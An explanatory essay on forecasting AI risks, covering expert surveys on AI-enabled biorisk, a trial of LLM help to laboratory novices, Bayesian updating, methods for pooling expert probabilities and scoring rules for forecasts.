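It is easy to read the 0.3% as the risk if AI does not pass the test. But a chart caption in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, a memo on the same study, gives it as the unconditional risk, so it already allows for the chance that AI passes. The 1.5% assumes that AI achieves the result in the first quarter of 2026, and it also refers to an epidemic in 2028. For one person who holds both beliefs,

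0.3% = P(pass) × 1.5% + P(no pass) × risk without a pass

The last term can't be negative, so P(pass) can be at most 0.3/1.5 = 20%. If the expert thinks the risk without a pass is 0.2%, P(pass) must be about 7.7%. An expert who gave both the 0.3% and 1.5% figures and also thought a pass was more likely than not would contradict herself.

Group medians don't have to obey this rule, because a different person may supply each one. All three of these invented experts are consistent:

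| | Unconditional risk | Risk if AI passes | Chance that AI passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 0.1% | 1.5% | 5% |
| Expert 2 | 0.3% | 0.4% | 60% |
| Expert 3 | 2% | 3% | 50% |
| Median | 0.3% | 1.5% | 50% |

The medians in the last row would contradict each other if a single person had given them. To check for contradictions, an analyst needs each expert's own set of answers.

The study's real medians look compatible, since most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030 and probably thought an early pass was unlikely. But the institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that OpenAI's o3 model already matched the virologists in April 2025, within months of the survey.

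The experts shouldn't necessarily all say 1.5% now, because some may conclude that the test was easier than they had thought. The 1.5% also includes whatever they would infer from an early pass about AI progress in general, so the rise of 1.2 percentage points isn't the effect of this one skill alone. A company that stopped its model from answering virology questions might not remove all of the extra risk.

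Protective measures also change the forecast. The median expert put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make an influenza virus. The median fell to 0.4% if AI companies also prevented people from getting around their models' safeguards and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

### Results that people already expect

A result can change a forecast only if the forecaster wasn't already counting on it. METR (2025) worked with the institute on a small pilot survey that shows this. Eight experts on AI forecasting and ten superforecasters estimated the probability that AI progress would become at least three times as fast before 2029. They then estimated it again on the assumption that AI did better than human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month:

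| | Experts (median) | Superforecasters (median) |
|---|---|---|
| No condition | 20% | 8% |
| AI does better at month-long projects | 20.5% | 18% |

The condition almost eliminated the gap. Another condition, a score above human level on a benchmark of day-long research tasks, was much less informative because many participants expected AI to reach it by 2027 anyway. As in the epidemic example, the conditional probability can't exceed the unconditional one divided by the chance of the result, so a forecaster who starts at 8% and is 90% sure of the result can't go above 8.9%.

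The two groups disagreed far more about extreme social effects, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year. For each of the four effects in the survey, the superforecasters' median was below 0.5% and the experts' was above 18%. Both groups raised their estimates by similar factors when they assumed faster AI progress, so the gap remained. If both groups think a result doubles the odds, someone at 0.5% moves to about 1% and someone at 18% moves to about 30%. They agree about the evidence but end up further apart in percentage points. METR treats the results as suggestive because the survey had only 18 participants, whose answers sometimes differed by several orders of magnitude.

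It makes sense to choose tests by how much their results would change people's minds. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters to produce 75 questions whose answers would significantly change the interviewees' views on AI risk. The researchers then estimated how informative each question was about whether AI will cause human extinction.

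### Forecasts of a laboratory trial

The Virology Capabilities Test measures what a model knows, not whether it can help an untrained person do laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether models can give that help with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had little or no laboratory experience. In the summer of 2025, the participants spent eight weeks on tasks that together simulated how a laboratory makes a virus. All of them could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off.

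The main outcome was whether a participant completed three core tasks. In the group with AI, 4 of 77 people did (5.2%), compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the group without it. The difference could easily be due to chance.

Before anyone knew the result, Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, had asked 77 people to predict it:

| Median forecast | Internet only | Internet and AI |
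|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The superforecasters came closest, and the biosecurity experts' medians were between those of the other two groups. The groups were small, and none of the differences the researchers tested was significant at the 5% level. When the researchers repeatedly redrew the sample at random, the groups kept the same order in more than 75% of cases. This was also a single trial in which very few people succeeded, which favoured forecasters who tend to give low numbers.

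Which group forecast best also depends on how the forecast will be used. A risk model may need the uplift, which is the success rate with AI divided by the rate without it. The superforecasters' medians imply an uplift of 2 and the virologists' imply 1.3, while the actual ratio was 0.8. The virologists greatly overestimated how many novices would succeed, but on this rough measure their estimate of how much AI would help was closer to the result than the superforecasters'.

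### What the result did to risk forecasts

Parry and colleagues also asked how likely it is that people will cause, deliberately or by accident, an outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does at least $1 trillion of damage. The median forecast before the trial's result was 0.3%, the same as in the institute's earlier study. Yet AI had matched the virologists by then, and the new question also covered costly outbreaks with fewer deaths. The earlier experts' conditional forecasts suggested an answer closer to 1.5%.

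This comparison has weaknesses. The panels differed, and some people in the later one may not have known about o3's score or may have trusted safeguards more. But conditional questions may also exaggerate how much people will change their forecasts. A question about one test directs all of a respondent's attention to that test, while a real result arrives among a lot of other news.

Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 forecasters learned the trial's result and answered again. Of these, 26 lowered their forecast of an outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The group's median forecast fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Among the 15 people who had best predicted the trial's result, the median fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

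The forecasters also considered a repeat of the trial in 2026 with newer models. Their median estimate of the risk was 0.3% if only 5% of the people with AI succeeded, 0.7% if 25% did and 1.3% if half did. A success rate of 5% instead of 25% would therefore more than halve the estimate. In the real trial, the success rate fell short of the 27% they had expected by about as much, but their original median of 0.3% fell by only a third. A smaller change was reasonable because models from 2025 are weaker evidence about 2028 than models from 2026 would be. The original median also already allowed for the chance that the trial would find little.

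Forecasts of the risk converged too. Before the result, the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200, and afterwards the range was much narrower. But the forecasters had also seen each other's answers, so we can't tell how much they converged because of the evidence and how much because they didn't want to stand out.

For the repeat in 2026, the forecasters expected a success rate of 7% with AI, with quartiles of 6% and 7.5%. If those quartiles describe the spread among forecasters, the forecasters agreed closely. But they would be far too narrow as a forecast of the result, because even if the true rate were exactly 7%, the observed rate in a trial with 77 people in the AI group would fall between 6% and 7.5% only 18% of the time.

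### From laboratory skill to expected deaths

These forecasters estimated the risk of an outbreak from laboratory skill in a single judgement. Luca Righetti, a senior author of the trial, had earlier split that judgement into parts, much as Murray and colleagues did when they linked benchmark tasks to cyberattacks. Righetti's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025) models attacks by individuals or very small groups who try to start an epidemic. The model multiplies six factors for each of three groups: how many people are in it, what share could make a virus, what share would escape detection, what share would try in a given year, how likely an attack is to turn into an epidemic, and how many people would die.

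Righetti defines dangerous AI capability by the results of future tests. One threshold is a randomised trial in which AI enables an extra 10% of people with a science or engineering degree to make a virus as complex as influenza. The other is that AI helps people to draw up attack plans that a panel of experts considers satisfactory. If AI crosses both and nobody takes countermeasures, the estimates change as follows:

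| | Current baseline | Both thresholds crossed |
|---|---|---|
| People able to carry out the technical steps | 89,000 | 981,000 |
| Yearly probability of an epidemic (90% range) | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15% to 13%) |
| Expected deaths per year | 2,000 | 14,000 |
| Reviewers' median probability | 0.1% | 0.6% |

The number of capable people grows 11-fold but the probability only sevenfold, because most of the newly capable people belong to groups that Righetti considers less likely to attempt an attack. A forecaster asked directly for the total could easily have missed this. The reviewers were six subject experts and five superforecasters.

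The web page for GovAI's report *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* gives different figures from the report itself. On the web page, the author's estimate rises from 0.1% to 0.6%, the same figures as the reviewers' medians, and the extra harm is about 10,000 deaths or $120 billion a year. In the report, the extra harm is 12,000 deaths or about $100 billion a year. Neither version has a revision date, so it is unclear which is current. The report's figures are safer to cite because readers can trace them to a table of inputs.

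In that table, multiplying the probability of 0.15% by the central estimate of 2.5 million deaths gives 3,750 expected deaths, but the table lists 2,000. The table probably mixes means and medians, because its central figures would multiply correctly, apart from rounding, if they were all means or all medians of lognormal distributions.

Hong and colleagues' trial allows a first comparison with Righetti's laboratory threshold. Success rates in its two groups differed by −1.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly −10 to +7, so a gain of 10 points was unlikely with mid-2025 models. The trial tested separate tasks that were simpler than making influenza, which suggests that the gain on the harder task would have been even smaller. But the threshold concerns graduates, who may work for longer than eight weeks and with better models.

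### Updating an estimate of uplift

So few people completed all three tasks that the main result is compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6. Hong and colleagues therefore fitted a model, after seeing the data, that combined all five of the trial's tasks. They estimated that AI multiplies success by 1.42 for a typical task of this kind (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62) and by 1.32 for the three core tasks together.

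Suppose Karim and Lena both thought before the trial that the uplift on a typical task was about 3. Karim's 90% interval ran from 1 to 9, and Lena's from 2 to 4.5. If we treat each belief as a lognormal distribution and the trial's estimate as a measurement with a bell-shaped error on the log scale, the update is a weighted average of logarithms. Each weight is 1/σ², so precise information counts for more:

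Karim: σ = ln(9/3)/1.645 = 0.668, so his weight is 2.24

Lena: σ = ln(4.5/3)/1.645 = 0.247, so her weight is 16.5

Trial: σ = (ln 2.62 − ln 0.74)/(2 × 1.96) = 0.323, so its weight is 9.61

Karim's new median is therefore

exp[(2.24 × ln 3 + 9.61 × ln 1.42)/(2.24 + 9.61)] = 1.6

with a 90% interval from 1.0 to 2.6. The same calculation takes Lena only to 2.3, with an interval from 1.6 to 3.1. Like Greta, she isn't conservative, but she ought to ask herself why her prior was so narrow. According to her prior and the trial's margin of error, an estimate of 1.42 or lower had only a 3% chance of occurring, compared with 16% according to Karim's.

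The calculation is approximate. The trial's estimate comes from a statistical model with its own prior, and Hong and colleagues chose that model after seeing how few people succeeded. If we used the raw ratio for the three core tasks instead (0.79, with an interval from 0.24 to 2.62), Karim's estimate would be 1.4 and Lena's would be 2.5.

A larger problem is that Karim and Lena may care about today's models and about people other than novices. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate. Their participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of those with access never showed a model a picture of their work. People who know more biology may be better at spotting a model's mistakes, though they may also need less help.

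One way to discount the trial is to widen its margin of error. Suppose that the uplift for today's models and users could differ from the trial's by a factor of 3 in either direction, again with 90% confidence. That adds 0.668² to the squared error of 0.323² and cuts the trial's weight from 9.61 to 1.82. If newer models probably help more, Karim and Lena can also multiply the trial's estimate by, say, 1.5:

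| Median uplift | Karim | Lena |
|---|---|---|
| Before the trial | 3 | 3 |
| Trial at full weight | 1.6 | 2.3 |
| Discounted for newer models and other users | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| Discounted and multiplied by 1.5 | 2.6 | 2.9 |

With both adjustments, the trial hardly changes either estimate. The factors of 3 and 1.5 are judgements, so an analyst should state them separately and let others dispute them.

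The strength of the trial's evidence depends on which hypotheses are compared. Under the same approximation, its estimate is about equally probable whether AI doubles success on a typical task or makes no difference, so it barely helps distinguish between these two. But the estimate is about 1,000 times as probable if AI makes no difference as if AI multiplies success by 5. Augenblick and colleagues found that people overreact to weak signals and underreact to strong ones. A reader who sees the headline "no significant difference" may therefore become too confident that AI gives no help, and not confident enough that mid-2025 models gave novices far less than a fivefold uplift.

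### Comparing movement with uncertainty

We can calculate how far Karim should have moved because we assumed how much the trial reveals, which we usually don't know for real forecasters. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, developed a test that doesn't require it. Movement, the sum of the squared changes in a probability p, should on average equal the fall in uncertainty, measured as p(1 − p). The earlier check of sports and option prices used the same rule, which holds between any two dates, even if nobody knows the outcome yet.

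Two coin tosses illustrate the rule. The chance that both coins land heads is 25% at first. If the first coin lands tails, the chance drops to 0%, and the movement is 0.25² = 0.0625. If it lands heads, the chance rises to 50% and then goes to either 0% or 100%, for a total movement of 0.25² + 0.5² = 0.3125. Each case happens half the time, so the average movement is 0.1875. This equals the initial uncertainty, 0.25 × 0.75.

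If movement averaged over many series of forecasts is larger than the fall in uncertainty, the forecasters may be neglecting their priors or overreacting to news. If it is smaller, they may be underweighting news or clinging too much to their priors. The comparison can't separate the two explanations in either case. It could also miss someone who both neglects the prior and underweights new evidence, because the errors can cancel. Separating the explanations requires full distributions, as with the weights β and γ in the chip experiments.

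Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than 3,000 forecasters who gave probabilities for nearly 300 geopolitical events. On average, movement was 20% larger than the fall in uncertainty. People who moved too much on one question tended to do so on others, so an organisation could use the test to give its forecasters individual feedback. But very noisy answers also increase movement, so a forecaster who enters careless numbers may look like one who overreacts.

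The test is much less useful for rare disasters. Augenblick and Rabin advise using it only when total movement across all the series is at least 3. A forecast that starts at 50% contributes 0.25 on average by the time the outcome is known, so about 12 such forecasts are enough. A forecast that starts at 0.3%, like those about the 2028 outbreak, contributes about 0.003, so the test would need roughly 1,000 of them.

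The test doesn't work for a series of best guesses about a quantity without natural limits, such as an incident rate or an uplift. Augenblick and Rabin prove that any such series, however erratic, could come from someone who updates perfectly. If forecasters also state their uncertainty, the test works, because the expected squared change in the mean has to equal the expected fall in variance (the square of the standard deviation).

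On the log scale, Karim's variance fell by 0.36 and the squared change in his estimate was 0.37, almost exactly what his prior implied. Lena's variance fell by only 0.022, but the squared change in her estimate was 0.076, more than three times as much. One surprising trial is weak evidence, but if her estimates regularly moved that much more than her stated uncertainty implied, her priors would be too narrow.

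### Does underestimating progress show conservatism?

Forecasters have repeatedly underestimated how well AI would do on tests. The Forecasting Research Institute has regularly surveyed a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public since the summer of 2025. Late that year, the median expert predicted that the best model would solve 14% of a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that this was 5 problems out of 15, so the score is imprecise, though forecasters had expected about two. The institute had also found that forecasters underestimated results on three earlier benchmarks.

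In April and May 2026, the panel forecast METR's 80% time horizon, which is how long a human expert needs for the software tasks that a model completes four times out of five. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the longest horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and that the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Less than three weeks later, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

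The forecast of 3.4 hours implies that the horizon doubles about every seven months. At that pace it would pass 8 hours in the autumn of 2027, but the median expert expected this by 2030 and the median superforecaster by 2028. Either many panel members expected progress to slow down or they didn't compare their two answers, but as with the epidemic study, the medians can't show which explanation is right.

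It is tempting to call such people conservative, since they seem not to learn from evidence of fast progress. But a forecaster who starts with a slow prior can be too low several years running without making any mistake in updating. Suppose three forecasters all expect 1.7 doublings a year, or one every seven months, and the true pace is three. Each year's count shows exactly three, but they rightly treat a single year as a measurement with a standard deviation of 0.5. Mina and Nils have priors with a standard deviation of 0.5, and Olga's is 0.354. Mina and Olga follow Bayes' theorem, while Nils gives each year's evidence only half its weight:

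| Expected doublings per year | Mina | Nils | Olga |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1.70 | 1.70 | 1.70 |
| After one year | 2.35 | 2.13 | 2.13 |
| After two years | 2.57 | 2.35 | 2.35 |

All three forecasts are too low every time. Only Nils is conservative, but his best guesses are the same as Olga's, so readers can't tell the two apart from a record of medians.

The number of misses can mislead too. If one new model beats forecasts on five benchmarks in the same month, that is one surprise, not five, because the same advance raised all the scores. Misses that continue after forecasters have seen the earlier results are better evidence of conservatism, though they aren't conclusive, as Mina's record shows.

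The institute rightly asks the same people more than once. In 2025 and again nine months later, 264 experts and superforecasters gave a probability distribution for AI's impact on society by 2040, on a ten-level scale that puts electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. The experts' mean rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, while 74% of participants stayed within one level of their first forecast. Whether these changes are small depends on how much nine months of news reveals about 2040. To judge that, the institute would have to ask panel members beforehand how likely they think various results are if progress is fast and if it is slow.

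A general tendency to discount news about AI also fits poorly with the forecasts for the laboratory trial. Models were already doing very well on biology tests by the time of that survey, so a forecaster who gave those scores too little weight should have expected little help for novices, but most forecasters expected more than the trial found. The panels were different, but together their errors look more like two mistaken priors than like conservatism. One prior was about how fast test scores would rise, and the other was about how much high scores would help a beginner in the laboratory.

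## Combining experts and scoring their forecasts

Panels rarely agree, but the company that consults one usually needs a single probability or distribution. Suppose Petra and Quentin have both examined a new AI agent. Petra gives a 0.1% chance that it will cause a serious data loss within a year, and Quentin gives 10%. The company will release the agent only if the risk is below 2%. Its decision depends on how it combines the two estimates:

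| Pooling rule | Pooled probability |
|---|---|
| Average of the probabilities | 5.05% |
| Geometric mean of the odds | 1.04% |
| Average weighted by test results, if Petra did much better | 0.4% |
| Average weighted by test results, if Quentin did much better | 9.7% |

### Averaging probabilities or odds

To find the geometric mean of two experts' odds, multiply the odds and take the square root:

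√(1/999 × 1/9) = 0.0105, which is a probability of 1.04%

The plain average is right if the company thinks that either Petra or Quentin understands the agent correctly but can't tell which. Half of 0.1% plus half of 10% is 5.05%. The geometric mean makes more sense if both have seen the same evidence and each has misjudged it by some factor, with overestimates as likely as underestimates.

The geometric mean is very sensitive to tiny probabilities. If Petra lowered her answer from 0.1% to one in a million, the average would stay at about 5%, but the geometric mean would fall to 0.03%. A single answer of 0% would reduce it to zero. This is a serious weakness for rare harms, because experts find very small probabilities hard to judge.

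Pooling the experts' odds does handle new evidence consistently. If a test result multiplies both experts' odds by 4, their pooled odds also rise by a factor of 4, whether the analyst pools before or after the update. By contrast, the average of their probabilities is 15.6% if the experts update first and 17.5% if the analyst updates the pooled figure. The analyst would have to give Quentin more weight after the result to remove this discrepancy, because he thought that result more likely.

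Satopää and colleagues (2014) found that a version of the geometric rule beat the simple average on questions from a geopolitical forecasting tournament. Such tournaments include few events as rare as 1 in 1,000, so this result doesn't settle which rule is better for Petra and Quentin.

Both rules can fail when experts know different things. Suppose two experts start from a base rate of 20%, and each finds a separate piece of reassuring evidence that lowers the probability to 10%. Any average of their answers is 10%, but someone with both pieces of evidence would estimate 4.7%. The facilitator should therefore find out what each expert knows and let them share it before pooling their forecasts.

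### Averaging distributions or quantiles

Experts who give full distributions leave the analyst with another choice. Suppose Petra and Quentin estimate the share of such agents that cause a serious loss each year. Their medians are 0.1% and 10%, each is 90% sure of being within a factor of 3, and both distributions are lognormal:

| Method | 5% quantile | Median | 95% quantile | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
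| Average the probabilities of each value | 0.04% | 1.0% | 24% | 6.3% |
| Average the quantiles | 1.7% | 5.1% | 15% | 6.3% |
| Average the quantiles on a log scale | 0.3% | 1.0% | 3.0% | 1.2% |

The first method keeps both opinions, so the pooled curve has two humps and almost no probability near its own median. SaferAI's method, which picks one expert at random for each simulation run, has the same effect. Averaging quantiles produces a single hump with a much narrower interval. On the log scale, this interval contains neither expert's median, so the pooled forecast puts most of its probability in a range that both experts consider unlikely.

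Averaging quantiles is reasonable when experts broadly agree and their differences are mostly noise. When their estimates differ by a factor of 100, averaging the probabilities shows the company how much the panel disagrees.

### Weights from test questions

The mathematician Roger Cooke developed the classical model, the best-known method for giving better experts more weight. Each expert gives 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles for a set of test questions whose answers the analyst knows. If the expert is well calibrated, about 5% of the true values should fall below the lowest quantile, 45% in each of the two middle ranges and 5% above the highest.

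The analyst measures the gap between these expected shares p and the observed shares s over N questions:

2N × Σ s ln(s/p)

The calibration score is the approximate probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would show, by chance, a gap at least as large as the expert's. Suppose 4 of the 20 true values fall outside Petra's 90% intervals, two on each side, and the rest are split evenly between the two middle ranges. Her gap is 1.8 and her score is 0.62. If 8 values fall outside Quentin's intervals, four on each side, and the rest are also split evenly, his gap is 12.4 and his score is 0.006.

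The model multiplies this score by an information score, which is higher for narrower distributions. Even if Quentin's information score is three times Petra's, she gets 97% of the weight. The pooled probability for the agent is then 0.97 × 0.1% + 0.03 × 10%, or about 0.4%. Analysts can also exclude experts whose calibration falls below a chosen threshold.

Colson and Cooke (2017) compared performance weights with equal weights in 33 expert studies. They used some of the test questions to set the weights and the rest to score both methods, and performance weights did better in 26 studies. Clemen (2008) had tested older studies in a similar way and found no clear advantage for performance weights. Both agree that these weights look better than they are when analysts test them on the same questions they used to set them.

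The model can give one expert nearly all the weight based on 20 answers. This is risky for AI, where an expert may know last year's incident counts well but judge next year's agents poorly. Equal weights are a safer default unless the test questions closely resemble the question being forecast, and the analyst can report the results from both weightings.

### One low probability in a chain of six

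The choice between the average and the geometric mean also matters in estimates of AI catastrophe. In one online survey, 42 people interested in existential risk gave probabilities for six steps that would all have to happen before an out-of-control AI system permanently disempowered humanity. Multiplying the group's average answers for the steps gives a probability of 18.7%.

That figure doesn't show how uncertain people are about each step. In a chain of six steps at 60% each, the overall probability is 4.7%. If one step is 10% instead, it falls to 0.8%, and raising another step to 100% brings it back only to 1.3%. Low and high values don't cancel out, because no probability can exceed 100%.

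A simulation can show the effect by picking one respondent's answer at random for each of the six steps and multiplying the answers. In 5,000 runs, the total risk was below 3% about half the time and at least 50% about one time in 20. This spread is a good reason to work with distributions. If the world is probably either quite safe or very dangerous, research into which it is may be more useful than a better average, and a plan designed for a middling risk may suit neither case. In the survey, the answer on whether people could contain a misaligned system was one of those that best separated safe worlds from dangerous ones.

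The argument's headline figure of 1.6% is the geometric mean of the odds across the runs, which is the wrong average. The runs represent possible states of the world, so the probability of catastrophe is the ordinary mean of their probabilities, 9.65%. The simulation's distribution rules out 1.6%, since a 1 in 20 chance of a risk of at least 50% contributes at least 2.5 percentage points. An analyst who accepts the distribution should therefore use 9.65% for a bet or a budget, although the geometric mean may be a sensible way to pool people's opinions.

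The simulation also mixes different people's answers, a problem that SaferAI's method avoids. Multiplying each person's own six answers gives a mean of 17.3%, though missing answers may explain part of the difference from the simulation's result. That result also depends on disaster having only one route, in which every step must succeed. If any of several routes would be enough, one route with a high probability makes the total probability high.

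### A Delphi study of 24 risks

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a study led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is the largest recent attempt to pool experts' distributions for AI harms. The team recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, 214 of whom completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. Between rounds, the experts saw the group's answers and anonymous reasons.

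Each expert judged only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each of the 24. For each risk, they distributed 100 percentage points over five levels of harm in the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this for a "business as usual" scenario without additional measures against AI risks, and for one in which governments and organisations make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts". Here are the average probabilities of a catastrophe for some of the risks:

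| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had an estimated chance of catastrophe of at least 10% over five years. With pragmatic measures, five were still above 10% and all 24 were at or above 5%. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a web summary of the study, notes that a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years would be intolerable under most risk-management frameworks.

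These figures are plain averages, so a minority of very worried experts can raise them a lot. If eight experts out of ten say 1% and two say 50%, the average is 10.8% and the median is 1%. Saeri and colleagues report that experts disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophe, so the medians could be quite different from the averages. The 95% interval for dangerous capabilities, 16.9% to 26.4%, describes how precisely the study measured the panel's average, not how much the experts disagreed.

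### What 24 risks of 5% add up to

If the 24 risks were independent and each had a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one by late 2030 would be

1 − 0.95²⁴ = 71%

This is the scenario with pragmatic measures. Under business as usual, 18 risks at 10% and six at 5% give an 89% chance that at least one occurs, if the risks are independent. Saeri and colleagues don't claim this, and they warn that they didn't ask for a joint probability and that the outcomes are probably correlated. But anyone who accepts all 24 figures has to explain why that chance should be much lower.

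Overlap between the categories explains part of this. A single terrorist attack with a biological weapon designed using AI could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. If a rushed release or weak regulation had made the attack possible, it could also count under competition and governance failure. The study's supplement says the 24 categories were designed to be mutually exclusive, while the main text says some overlap. If the 24 categories carried only as much separate risk as six independent ones, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 26%.

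The definition of catastrophe is also broader than in ordinary use. An outcome qualifies if it causes more than a million deaths, at least $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable damage in one of eight other areas, such as privacy or democratic norms. The financial threshold is much easier to reach than the one for deaths. One expert wrote that it would be hard to keep the costs of discriminatory AI below $20 billion a year with pragmatic measures. Added up over five years, such losses reach $100 billion without any single disaster. Another expert asked whether to count all of this harm or only the part that wouldn't have happened without AI.

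The scale also has a gap between "severe" losses, which end at $10 billion, and "catastrophic" ones, which begin at $100 billion. Saeri and colleagues raised the catastrophic threshold from $10 billion after pilot testers called it too low. Experts who expect a $50 billion loss must choose a level that doesn't fit, and some will choose the higher one.

Finally, the form may have raised the answers through partition dependence, the tendency to lean towards an even spread of probability across the options shown. An even spread over five levels gives catastrophe 20%. If an expert believes the chance is 1% but moves a quarter of the way towards an even spread, they report 5.75%. The results for AI welfare fit this explanation. Experts struggled to rate this risk because the scale covered no harm to AI systems, yet it too received at least a 5% chance of catastrophe. The researchers could test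 the effect by giving some experts a form with several levels above a million deaths and others a form with fewer levels overall.

Saeri and colleagues describe their numbers as summaries of expert belief, not calibrated frequencies. They also note that people who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually worried about AI. The ranking of risks is probably more reliable than the percentages, because a survey form that raises every answer affects the order less. Comparing the 5% or 10% directly with a legal or engineering limit on risk would be a mistake.

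### Scoring a probability

Checking whether forecasters deserve trust requires a score that rewards honest answers. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The logarithmic score is −ln of the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Lower is better for both:

| | Brier, no data loss | Brier, data loss | Log, no data loss | Log, data loss |
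|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petra (0.1%) | 0.000001 | 0.998 | 0.001 | 6.9 |
| Quentin (10%) | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.105 | 2.3 |

Forecasters get the best expected result from either score by stating what they believe. If Quentin believes the probability is 10% and reports p, his expected Brier score is 0.1(1 − p)² + 0.9p², which is lowest at p = 10%.

The scores differ most for rare events. If a forecaster had given one in a million and the data loss happened, the Brier score would be 0.999998, hardly worse than Petra's, but the log score would be 13.8, twice hers. The log score therefore penalizes careless tiny probabilities, and the penalty is infinite if an event given 0% occurs. This is an advantage when forecasting AI disasters, because the difference between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a million matters a great deal.

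Brier scores are comparable only if they are calculated on the same questions with the same formula. Some tournaments add the squared errors for "yes" and "no", which doubles the score. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) reports that pooling improved accuracy in forecasting tournaments, to a Brier score of 0.146 for superforecasters and 0.195 for regular forecasters.

### Scoring a distribution

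Nobody observes an incident rate directly, so the analyst has to turn a distribution for the rate into a forecast of next year's count and score that. Ana and Ben, who both expected 2 leaks a year, would get these log scores:

| Leaks next year | Ana's probability | Ben's probability | Ana's score | Ben's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14% | 33% | 1.97 | 1.11 |
| 1 to 4 | 80% | 54% | 0.22 | 0.62 |
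| 5 or more | 6% | 13% | 2.81 | 2.04 |

Ben scores better in extreme years and Ana in ordinary ones. If her narrower distribution for the rate is justified, ordinary years will be common enough for her to score better overall.

The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, avoids the need to divide the outcomes into groups. For every value x, it takes the Brier score of the forecast "the quantity will be at most x", then adds these up over all x:

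CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1[y ≤ x])² dx

Here F(x) is the probability the forecaster gave to values up to x, y is the true value, and the bracket is 1 if y is at most x and 0 otherwise. For a point estimate, the CRPS is its distance from y. Suppose the true average loss per incident is €4 million. A forecaster who spread the probability evenly between €3 million and €5 million scores 0.17, one who spread it between 0 and €10 million scores 0.93, and one who spread it between €8 million and €10 million scores 4.67.

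The score is in the same unit as the quantity, so a few huge losses can dominate a forecaster's record. If being wrong by a given factor matters equally at every loss size, analysts can avoid this by scoring the logarithm of the loss.

Coverage, the share of intervals that contain the truth, is easier to explain than the CRPS or log score. But a forecaster can get 90% coverage on 90% intervals by making nine of every ten extremely wide and the other extremely narrow. Coverage is useful for detecting overprecision, but those scores are better for comparing forecasters.

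### 250 years of data

Scoring rules cannot quickly settle a dispute about rare events. The experts in the biosecurity study put the yearly risk of a major human-caused epidemic at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matched top virologists early. If two people each defended one of these figures, they would probably have to wait many years for the evidence to favour one of them by 20 to 1.

A year with an epidemic multiplies the odds in favour of 1.5% by 1.5/0.3 = 5. A year without one divides them by 99.7/98.5 = 1.012. If 1.5% is correct, the average change in the log odds per year is

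0.015 × ln 5 − 0.985 × ln 1.012 = 0.0122

Odds of 20 to 1 require a total change of ln 20, or 3.0, which takes about 250 years at this average rate. If 0.3% is correct, the average yearly change is 0.0072 in the other direction, and reaching odds of 20 to 1 in favor of 0.3% takes about 400 years.

The dispute could end sooner by chance, since two epidemics within 18 years would favour 1.5% by 20 to 1. But the calculation assumes that the risk stays constant for centuries, and AI systems change within months, so no long record will ever exist to settle a dispute about the risk in 2028.

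### Smaller events and precursors

Forecasters can get evidence much faster from more frequent events. If two people disagree by the same factor of 5 about smaller incidents, with one expecting 0.3 a year and the other 1.5, it takes about 2.5 years for the evidence to favor the correct rate by 20 to 1 if the higher rate is right, and about 4 years if the lower one is.

Experts still have to extrapolate from the frequency of small events to the frequency of large ones. One expert might think that harms 100 times as large are 100 times as rare, while others might think they are only 10 times as rare, or 1,000 times. Even if these experts agreed on the frequency of small incidents, their estimates for large ones could differ by a factor of 100.

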